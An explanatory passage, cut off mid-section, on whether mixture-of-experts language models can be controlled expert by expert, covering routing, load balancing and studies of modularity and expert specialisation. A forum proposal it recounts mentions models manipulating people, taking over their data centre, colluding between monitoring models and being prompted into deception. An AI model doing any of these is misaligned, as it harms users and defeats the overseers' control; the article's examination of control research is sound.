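# Can mixture-of-experts models be controlled by assigning experts to behaviours? The evidence for modular control in neural networks

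## Mixture-of-experts models and the idea of controlling them expert by expert

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, in each layer. A small learned function, the router, picks a few of them to run on any given piece of text. Many of the largest open language models now use this design. Developers adopted it to save computation, because a model can have hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and use only a few per cent of them at a time.

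The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are separate blocks of parameters, and software can log which ones run. This has suggested a way to control the model. A developer might assign a behaviour, or a body of dangerous knowledge, to one expert, and then increase that expert's influence, restrict it to certain users or delete it. The architecture sets the number of experts and how the router chooses among them, but each expert's role depends on training.

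### From a transformer layer to a layer of experts

Language models cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that update a hidden state for each token. The hidden state is a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from other tokens into a token's hidden state, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's state separately. The layer adds the outputs of both parts to the hidden state instead of overwriting it, so later layers receive a running total. The model uses the final total to compute probabilities for the next token.

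In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer puts a set of smaller feed-forward networks and a router in its place, and leaves attention as it was. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) writes out the inside of one expert:

$$E(h) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\right)$$

Each expert is the same kind of network as the feed-forward network in a dense model. It multiplies the hidden state $h$ by two matrices separately, producing two vectors, which are shorter than $h$ in models with many small experts. It then applies a non-linear function $\sigma$ to one vector, multiplies the result by the other vector entry by entry, and uses a third matrix to convert the product back to the length of $h$.

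The router is simpler still. In the form that *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) sets out, it is a single matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the hidden state gives each expert a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$s = W_r h, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Top-k routing keeps the set $T$ of the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities and runs only those. The layer's output is a weighted sum of what they return:

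$$g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(h)$$

The gate weight $g_i$ is expert $i$'s share of the output. Some models skip the division and use $p_i$ directly. According to *Mixture-of-Experts* (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026), many recent models keep the division because the output would otherwise be weak when the router spreads its probability thinly over many experts and most of it falls on ones that aren't selected.

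This process repeats for each token at each layer. Two tokens in the same sentence can therefore take different expert paths (the sequence of experts from the first layer to the last), and the same word can take different paths in different contexts.

### One token through four experts

Suppose the hidden state is $h = (1, 2)$, the layer has four experts, and $k = 2$. Let the router's rows be $(0, 1)$, $(1, 0)$, $(0.5, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$. The table gives the resulting scores and an invented output for each expert. In a real run, experts 3 and 4 would produce no output because the router does not select them.

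| Expert | Score | Probability | Output | Gate weight | Gate weight with expert 1 barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.61 | (4, 0) | 0.73 | none |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.22 | (0, 2) | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.14 | (3, 1) | none | 0.38 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.03 | (−2, 5) | none | none |

Experts 1 and 2 run. The layer's output is 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2), or about (2.92, 0.54), and adding it to the old hidden state gives (3.92, 2.54).

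If we now bar expert 1 by setting its score to minus infinity before the selection, expert 3 moves into the top two, the output becomes about (1.13, 1.62), and the new hidden state is (2.13, 3.62). Expert 2's weight more than doubles, even though we barred only expert 1. Expert 3 also replaces part of expert 1's contribution, because their outputs happen to be similar. The change can affect routing in the next layer too. If that layer had the same router, and we ignore attention, its expert 2 would dominate in the normal run with a gate weight of 0.80, but its expert 1 would dominate after the bar, with a weight of 0.82.

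A second way to disable an expert is to let the router select it and then replace its output with zeros. No other expert takes its place, and the layer's output shrinks to (0, 0.54). The first method can make an expert look dispensable merely because another expert was available to replace it. Disabling expert 4 by either method changes nothing for this token.

### Shared experts, load balancing and current models

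Many models add one or two shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the router's scores and add their output to the weighted sum. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes shared experts as intended to capture common features, leaving the routed experts free to learn specialised ones. This limits control by expert selection, because whatever training stores in a shared expert stays active for every token.

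Routers also need a push to use all their experts. Left alone, a router tends to favour the few that happened to do well early in training. Those then receive most of the training signal and improve further, and the rest stay idle. Load balancing is the counter-pressure. The standard version, from an early design known as Switch Transformers that sends each token to a single expert, adds a penalty to the training objective:

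$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha\,N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts, the penalty is $\alpha$ when tokens and probabilities are spread evenly, 2.08$\alpha$ when one expert gets 70% of both and the others get 10% each, and 4$\alpha$ when one expert gets everything. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the router's probabilities for overloaded experts. ElKady and colleagues point out that some tokens therefore go to an expert that is not their best match.

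Newer models mostly use other methods to balance the traffic between experts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes adding small biases to the router's choices and adjusting them during training in steps of 0.001 to even out the traffic. The model also keeps a penalty, with a weight of only 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence. Both methods count tokens without accounting for what the tokens are about, and this matters for how experts specialise.

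The number of experts has grown a great deal. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, follows the design from GShard, a translation system with more than 600 billion parameters, to Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer. Both run two experts per token. The survey argues that when experts are few and large, each tends to relearn the same common abilities, and the router can combine knowledge only in coarse blocks. Later designs use more, smaller experts.

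DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* all describe models of this finer-grained kind. DeepSeek (2026) announced in September that it was phasing out V4-Pro in favour of the smaller V4.1-Flash.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
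| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 2 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| A.X K2 | 256 | 8 | 1 | 688 billion | 33 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 384 | 6 | 1 | 552 billion | 8 billion (input), 16 billion (output) |

Developers still build dense models. The open model family in *K2-Horizon* (2026) includes both kinds, and its two mixture-of-experts models use ordinary feed-forward networks in their first three layers.

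V4.1-Flash has 15,360 routed experts, 384 in each of its 40 layers. Based on the published dimensions, each has about 35 million parameters, and together they make up roughly 98% of the model. But only six run in each layer for an output token, and these account for about half of the parameters used. The other half, mostly attention and shared experts, is used for every token. Deleting routed experts can therefore remove a large share of the model's parameters while leaving intact a substantial part of the computation for each token.

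*DeepSeek-V4* also uses "experts" to mean whole models, each trained separately in a domain such as mathematics or coding, rather than sub-networks inside a layer. DeepSeek then uses these models as teachers for a single final model, which has no mathematics expert that could be removed.

### Where the idea of control came from

The name "mixture of experts" suggests that a model could be controlled expert by expert. Work on modular neural networks from 1991 onward proposed the design as a way to divide a problem among several networks. If the experts divide the work into tasks that people recognise, then people could tell what a model is doing from the router's choices, and could remove a skill by removing an expert.

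At the end of 2022, a contributor to an online AI safety forum asked whether mixture-of-experts models are easier to interpret than dense ones, and gave two reasons they might be. First, the complexity of a connected system probably grows at least with the square of the number of its units, so five systems of $n/5$ units should be easier to study than one system of $n$. (If it grows exactly with the square, the five together have a fifth of the complexity.) Second, the architecture forces specialisation, which would help researchers guess what a group of neurons is for. If both reasons held, and the models could match dense ones in ability, safety researchers might have reason to promote the design.

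The replies were mostly sceptical. One respondent objected to the argument from size that nobody could yet fully explain even a small language model such as GPT-2 small, so a hundredth of a very large model would still be too big to understand. This objection has held up better than the respondent's assumption about the number of experts. The respondent assumed 10 to 100 experts, with 100 to 10,000 neurons in each. V4.1-Flash has 384 experts per layer, but each still has 2,304 hidden units, for a total of about 35 million across all layers.

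The same respondent granted that for some tasks it might be enough to see which expert is active, and when. But the respondent doubted that a single expert would contain the things safety researchers most want to find, such as a model's goals or the idea of lying to a person as a means to an end. Transformers already split attention into parallel "heads" that do somewhat different things, the respondent pointed out, and this had helped interpretability only a little. The respondent also briefly raised the possibility behind the control proposal, that targeted ablations (switching off parts of a network to see what it loses) might be easier in a mixture-of-experts model.

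Another respondent pointed out that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, responds only to the loss that the developer writes down, so wanting experts to match human categories has no effect unless the loss includes that goal. The respondent also objected that the original argument would predict that attention heads are easy to interpret, which attempts had largely failed to show. The point about the loss is the strongest in the debate, and the balancing penalty supports it, because that penalty only encourages even traffic across experts. The point is weaker against training that does write the desired division into the objective, or that directly controls which parameters learn from which data.

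The respondent also complained that mixture-of-experts models need too much memory, citing one with 1.1 trillion parameters that performed about as well as a dense model with 6.7 billion. The problem is real, because every expert must be held in memory whether or not it runs, but developers have built open mixture-of-experts models anyway.

The control proposal became explicit later, when a commenter on another forum took DeepSeek's success with the architecture as a reason to pursue gradient routing, a kind of training in which chosen data may update only chosen parameters. The commenter argued that if developers could reliably confine a kind of knowledge to particular experts, they could switch those experts off for tasks that did not need them. A model without knowledge of human psychology would be worse at manipulation, and one without knowledge of its own operating system would struggle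 to take over its data centre. Models set to monitor each other would find it harder to collude without knowledge of game theory. The commenter hoped for a "high-assurance" model from which no clever prompt could extract deception, because the weights that perform it would be inaccessible. The commenter suggested starting with toy problems.

Even if experts can specialise in subjects, that argument would not automatically extend to behaviours such as deception. A developer can collect texts about psychology, operating systems or game theory, whereas deception can occur in work on potentially any subject. It also draws on abilities that honest work needs, such as anticipating what a reader will believe.

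The main alternative to expert-level control for adjusting a running model is the steering vector, a direction that an experimenter adds to the model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. Steering doesn't require experts, so it also works on dense models.

### Four separate claims

"Experts can be controlled" bundles together at least four claims:

1. Localisation: the behaviour or knowledge depends on a small, identifiable part of the network.
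2. Assignability: the developer can decide in advance which part that will be.
3. Selectivity: an intervention on that part changes the target much more than it changes everything else.
4. Durability: a function that the developer has removed stays removed under further training.

Even the first can't be shown from a router's log alone and requires an intervention. An expert may run on every line of Python without the model depending on it for Python, because another expert would do the job nearly as well, as expert 3 partly did in the worked example.

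A behaviour can be localised without being assignable. Training might concentrate arithmetic in a single expert, but in a different one each time the developer trains the model from a new random start. The developer would then have to find the right expert after training, which requires examples of the behaviour. Examples of arithmetic are easy to get, but getting examples may be the whole difficulty for a harmful behaviour that a model shows rarely or hides during testing. Choosing which experts process each token does not by itself assign behaviours to experts. In the first three layers of the *DeepSeek-V4* models, a fixed hash function of the token's identity picks the experts, so every token's destination is known before training begins. This assigns vocabulary but not behaviour, because a given token goes to the same experts in those layers whether it appears in a toxicology lecture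 or a murder plot.

Even if a developer gets the target knowledge into expert 7, control may not be selective, because that expert may do other things as well. Load balancing makes this likely for rare behaviours. With 384 experts and six selected per token, balanced routing sends each expert about 1.6% of all tokens. A behaviour that concerns one token in ten thousand could then make up at most 0.64% of expert 7's traffic, unless the developer exempted that expert from balancing. Removing the expert would also change the gate weights of the other experts in its layer and the routing in later layers. A drop in the target behaviour is therefore little evidence of selective control until someone has also measured the effect on other behaviours.

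Deleting experts can remove a skill selectively at first, but the effect may not last. The attention layers, the shared experts and the remaining routed experts may keep most of what the skill requires, so a little further training could restore it. This matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can do that training. Any capable model can learn new material, so the speed of relearning is informative only when compared with how fast a model that never saw the material learns it. If the edited model needs far fewer steps, it had kept much of the skill.

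## Whether ordinary neural networks contain separable modules

Dense models have no experts, so any modules inside them must come from training. If training tends to sort functions into separate groups of parameters anyway, a developer might only need to match the experts to those groups. If training mixes functions, it will probably mix them inside experts too.

The experiments below mostly concern neurons and the weights between them. A neuron here is a hidden unit that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a non-linear function and outputs a single number.

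### Clusters in the wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules in the weights alone, without running the network on any data. They treated each network as a graph in which the absolute value of a weight is the strength of the connection between two neurons. An algorithm then split the neurons into $k$ clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$, aiming for strong connections inside clusters and weak ones between them. The score for a split is the normalised cut:

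$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave cluster $i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength attached to its neurons. Dividing the score by $k$ gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that crosses its boundary, so a lower score means a more clusterable network.

Sparse networks are easy to divide into clusters regardless of what they have learned, so Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. In small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and then pruned of 90% of their connections, 71% of the average cluster's connection strength crossed its boundary, against 74% in the shuffled copies (both with ten clusters). Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, widened the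 gap to 67% against 74%. Large image classifiers from other research groups were also reliably more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffles.

So training arranges connections into clusters, but the effect is small. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In that version, five of the ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, were less clusterable than all of their own shuffles.

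It's also unclear what the clusters do. Filan and colleagues tried to link them to function by showing networks two digits side by side. Some networks had to add the digits and report the last digit of the sum, which should reward processing each half separately. Others saw two examples of the same digit and only had to name it. As predicted, the adding networks were more clusterable than the naming networks relative to shuffled versions of themselves, but not in absolute terms. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) cautions that "modularity" in graph theory differs in important ways from an engineer's notion of a functional module, which is the notion relevant to control.

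### Masks that isolate a function

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) started with a task and looked for the weights that perform it. They froze a trained network, attached an on/off switch to every weight, and trained only the switches on examples of that task. A penalty pushed each switch towards "off" unless the task needed that weight. The weights left on are the module for the task. Reversing all the switches removes the module and tests whether the network can still do other tasks.

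One network learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, using the same input and output units for both operations. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped a good deal in the first and last layers but less in the hidden layers, so the network had at least partly separated the two operations. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

Another network had to compute two separate sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with different input and output units for each. It learned two adders with few weights in common, although one would have been enough. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights for the first sum, accuracy on it fell to 20%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. The separation was clearer in a recurrent network, where the accuracies were 2% and 100%. Weight sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the computations were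 the same.

The most encouraging result for control comes from image classifiers. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, which removed the weights that only that class needed. Accuracy on the class fell sharply, with little damage to the other nine. Without its aeroplane weights, a network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. The weights for a class were therefore localised and fairly selective, even though nobody had designed the network to be modular.

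Masks have three limitations. A mask requires labelled examples of the function, which a developer may not have for a harmful behaviour. It picks out individual connections throughout the network, not a block that a developer could have chosen beforehand. The separation between functions may also depend on spare capacity. When Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of tasks, freezing the weights that each one used, the tasks shared few weights until the spare capacity ran out. A language model, which has to fit much of human writing into its parameters, may have little spare capacity.

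The duplicated adder poses a different problem. If a network learns the same skill twice because the skill comes up in two settings, deleting one copy leaves the other working.

### Later layers compensate for damage

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating a component can badly understate how much it matters. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays.

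They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt and let the rest of the model run. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should usually be at least as large, because replacing the output removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that use it.

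The difference came from later layers. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 caused the attention part of layer 20 to contribute much more than normal. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less after an ablation. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, removing a layer that normally adds 2 points to the right answer's score would lower the score by only about 0.6 points.

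Only the attention response looks like a backup taking over. The weaker push from the feed-forward layers is more like a thermostat, and at layer 23 of 32 it accounted for almost all of the compensation. A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a component does little, and it doesn't prove that a second copy exists. By using a model trained without dropout, McGrath and colleagues ruled out an earlier explanation, that models learn to tolerate damage because dropout damages them during training.

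Similar corrections also happen in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the hidden state. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The pattern was absent early in training and developed during pretraining. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't have it.

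Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution, and the next layer adjusted its correction to match. This affects turning a component up as well as switching it off, because the next layer may cancel part of the increase. They suggest this cancellation helps explain why steering a model often takes extreme amplification.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it. They used 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

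Causal tracing is a method for locating a fact in a model. The experimenter gives the model a prompt, such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in, and adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject. In this example, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then copies activity from a run without noise into the noisy run, a few layers at a time, and identifies the layers carrying the fact by how much of the probability they restore.

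The edits used ROME, a method that changes a single feed-forward matrix to make the model give a new, false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13).

Those figures could understate how much tracing can explain, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But tracing also added little when Hase and colleagues repeated the test with three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Layer choice explained less of the variation in those tests, 58.5% on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The study covered only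 short factual prompts and two fairly small models, so the result may not carry over to behaviours or to larger systems.

Their tentative explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so, while an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If that's right, a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored or that the original fact is gone. For a method that changes individual experts, this means that the expert most active on a topic isn't necessarily the best one to change, and that changing an expert successfully doesn't show that it held the knowledge.

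### Superposition and the dispute over neurons

Until recently, many interpretability researchers would have given a more basic reason to doubt that clean modules exist, namely that many individual neurons respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) described individual neurons as unnatural units for human understanding for this reason. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

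The leading explanation was superposition. A layer with $n$ neurons can have only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If most concepts are absent most of the time, a network can give each concept its own direction with only occasional interference. It can then represent more concepts than it has neurons, but each concept is spread over several neurons.

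Two neurons can represent three concepts using the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Later layers can distinguish the concepts as long as only one is present. Deleting the first neuron removes A and weakens B and C. Deleting the second leaves A unchanged but turns both B and C into (−0.5, 0), so later layers can no longer distinguish them. Neither deletion affects only one concept, and if the concepts are unrelated, nobody could predict the side effects from the purpose of the deletion. Deleting an expert, which is a group of neurons, would likewise remove all the unrelated concepts packed together inside it.

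In October 2026, Cammarata disputed that explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its evidence, including a circuit that Cammarata had helped to discover. The essay argues that neurons mostly do group related things. For example, a neuron that detects the letters "iy" grows to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The result can look arbitrary to someone who sees only the end of the process. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", and estimates that in the dense model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. According to the essay, the estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how far down into weak activations one looks. The essay also reports that dense and mixture-of-experts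 models look roughly similar.

Other groups had reached compatible results by different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to untangle the activations. Anthropic's follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examined what neurons contribute to the output, not only what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

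Even when researchers can read how a network represents a fact, the fact can be spread across many neurons, and a single neuron may serve unrelated facts. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's function is clear, but deleting it to remove hacking knowledge would also interfere with the model's knowledge of the New Testament. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

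Two studies measured how many neurons a model needs at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each run raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. A pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the increase in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 per token and the largest about 286,000.

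The newer work is good evidence that neurons are easier to understand than most researchers believed, which weakens the argument that superposition makes clean modules impossible. It is much less direct evidence that behaviours are separable. A developer who knows what each neuron does is more likely to predict the side effects of deleting some of them, but a behaviour may still depend on many neurons that also have other functions.

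### Training dense networks to be more modular

Training could also push a network towards modularity directly. Filan and colleagues added a clusterability penalty to the training of very small digit classifiers. Combined with pruning, it reduced the share of connection strength crossing cluster boundaries from 59% to 46%, while test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the share fell from 84% to 74% without reducing accuracy, but shuffled copies of those networks had an even lower share, 68%. The penalty had apparently changed the sizes of the weights more than their arrangement. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha and colleagues later trained networks with their own clusterability loss and reported that the networks learned smaller, separate circuits (a circuit is the part of a network that a task uses).

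OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) forces most of a model's weights to be zero throughout training, so each neuron can connect to only a few others. The researchers then pruned each model down to the smallest circuit that could still do a given simple task. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar prediction error. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so later layers didn't compensate enough to preserve it. This is some of the best evidence that training can produce localised functions in a language model.

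A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. But the behaviours in the circuit experiments were simple, and sparsity doesn't let the developer choose where in the network a function will go.

### What this predicts for experts

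Experts in the same mixture-of-experts layer have no connections to each other by design, which is the kind of separation the clusterability penalty is meant to create. But they share a hidden state, so later layers receive their combined outputs. The result from Golechha and colleagues suggests that separate wiring can help separate functions, but the wiring alone doesn't determine which function each expert takes on, or whether people would recognise it.

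If sharing depends more on where inputs arrive than on the computation itself, as the double-addition experiment suggests, experts should divide the work more readily by kind of token or text than by skill. A skill used in several kinds of text could then end up in several experts.

Removing one expert should often have little effect, even if the model normally uses it. The router can send the token to a substitute, another expert may have learned the same thing, and later layers may partly compensate for the removal. Any of these could explain why experimenters have found no effect from removing a single expert. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to remove groups of experts and measure how the remaining layers respond. Methods such as gradient routing try to avoid the problem by controlling which parts of the network learn what during training.

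Experts can also look more specialised than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons seemed unusually selective when measured only on the tokens that the router sent them. But the neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm sorted the same tokens. Much of the apparent specialisation therefore came from how the tokens were sorted rather than from what the experts had learned to do with them. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the identity of the token.

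## What experts respond to: evidence from routing records

Routing records are the easiest evidence to collect about what experts do. A researcher runs a model on texts from known sources and saves which experts the router selected for each token at each layer, and with what weights.

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Thinking*, used a simple summary of such a log. For each expert $i$ and set of texts $D$, they computed how often the expert runs:

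$$\Phi(i, D) = \frac{\text{tokens in } D \text{ for which expert } i \text{ runs}}{\text{tokens in } D}$$

An expert counted as a mathematics expert if its frequency on school mathematics problems was more than 0.3 above its frequency on general instructions. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which handles both images and text, most of these experts were in the middle layers.

An expert labelled for one kind of text may mostly process other kinds. Suppose an expert runs on 45% of mathematical tokens and 10% of all other tokens, which makes it a mathematics expert by this rule. If 1% of the model's text is mathematical, mathematics makes up only about 4% of what the expert processes, so deleting the expert would mostly affect other text.

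Routing depends on the form of the input as well as its subject. When Xu and colleagues turned written mathematics problems into images, the router chose different experts for the same problems, and in the middle layers the difference grew as the images became more complex. Routing logs also record only which experts were selected, and a selected expert can add almost nothing to the hidden state.

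### The disagreement in 2024

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, checked whether any of Mixtral's eight experts per layer specialised in subjects such as mathematics, biology or philosophy. They recorded which experts received each token in the first, middle and last layers, using text from The Pile, a large public collection from many sources. To their surprise, each expert's share of the tokens was nearly the same for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The shares differed slightly only for a set of artificial mathematics exercises.

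The patterns that did appear were mostly syntactic. For example, indentation in computer code always went to the same experts, and the Python word "self" often did too. Consecutive tokens also shared experts more often than chance would predict. In the middle layer, they had the same first-choice expert 24–28% of the time, against an expected 12.5%.

The developers of OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer, reported later that year that text from different domains activated markedly different experts. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) cite similar findings for several other models. They regard Mixtral as the exception and suspect that its developers built it from a dense model, with every expert in a layer starting as a copy of the same feed-forward network. With only eight experts per layer, Mixtral may also have had little room to divide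 text by subject.

### Why routing follows the hidden state

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's own explanation for these patterns starts from the router's arithmetic. A router multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W_r$, so the scores for two tokens with hidden states $h$ and $h'$ differ by $W_r(h - h')$. This puts a limit on how far apart the scores can be:

$$\|W_r h - W_r h'\| \le \|W_r\|\,\|h - h'\|$$

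Here $\|W_r\|$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If two hidden states are close together, their scores must be close too, and the tokens will mostly go to the same experts. (The version they prove is tighter, because it concentrates on the directions in which real hidden states vary most.)

Tokens with similar scores can have very different hidden states. Suppose the hidden state in the earlier worked example had a third coordinate, and every row of the router had a zero in that position. The states (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) would then get identical scores despite being far apart. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found in five models that tokens with similar hidden states got similar scores, but tokens with different hidden states sometimes got similar scores too.

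Whole passages with similar average hidden states also used similar experts. A web page and a mathematics text usually had less similar hidden states than two texts of the same kind, and this difference is enough to produce the differences in expert use between domains that OLMoE's developers logged.

On this account, understanding what experts specialise in is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, which nobody can fully do yet. Two experiments show the difficulty. In one, researchers logged which experts three mixture-of-experts models used on solutions that 60 different models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions. Solutions to the same question by two different models overlapped by about 60% in their most-used experts. The overlap was about the same for one model's solutions to two different questions, so which model wrote the solution mattered about as much as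 which problem it solved.

The other experiment compared the experts a model uses while reading a prompt with those it uses while generating an answer. In its later layers, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Once it began answering the exam question, its choice of experts diverged from those used for the Wimbledon passage. When the researchers kept only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts but by much more on text that models had generated. A developer who relied only on prompt logs to choose which experts to delete could therefore badly underestimate the damage.

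The word "myth" in the title overstates the argument. Hidden states carry information about subject matter, so a router that follows their geometry may well be sorting text by subject. The argument does make it less likely that the router provides a separate classification of text that people could read more easily than the hidden states.

### Experts that run on every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for experts that the router favours regardless of subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, into nine domains and averaged the router's probabilities for each expert within each domain. They defined a layer's "standing committee" as the experts that reach the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains and best combine a high average rank with little variation.

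They found such committees in every layer of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. No committee had more than five members, but some received most of the router's probability. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5%. That model also has two shared experts in each layer, which are meant to handle common work, but the router still concentrated on a few of the other experts.

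The 70.5% may not describe ordinary text, however, because by default Wang, Xu and colleagues logged only the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same words whatever the subject, which would tend to produce similar hidden states and so similar routing. Logging only the last token would also help explain how four experts can dominate in a model whose training spreads tokens over all 64, because that token barely affects the overall distribution.

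A repeat of the analysis on web text in ten languages also found small committees, which took between 12% and 66% of the probability, so exam prompts can't be the whole explanation. But many of the members changed. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the committee was experts 4, 14, 47 and 61 for exam questions, and experts 4, 6, 22 and 25 for web text. The evidence that a small group dominates is therefore stronger than the evidence that the same group dominates for every kind of text.

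Barring the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced accuracy on MMLU from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer, and the model often gave no answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with barring random experts or equally busy ones outside the committee. The result therefore shows that the model relies on these experts to answer exam questions, but not that it relies on them more than on others. Either way, a developer who wanted to remove one subject would have to avoid barring these experts.

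### Narrow labels and mixed contents

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, measured how much an expert adds when it runs by multiplying its gate weight by the length of its output vector, $g_i\|E_i(h)\|$. For every expert in 14 layers across three models, they collected the 20 passages in which it scored highest. A language model then wrote a one-sentence description of what the expert does.

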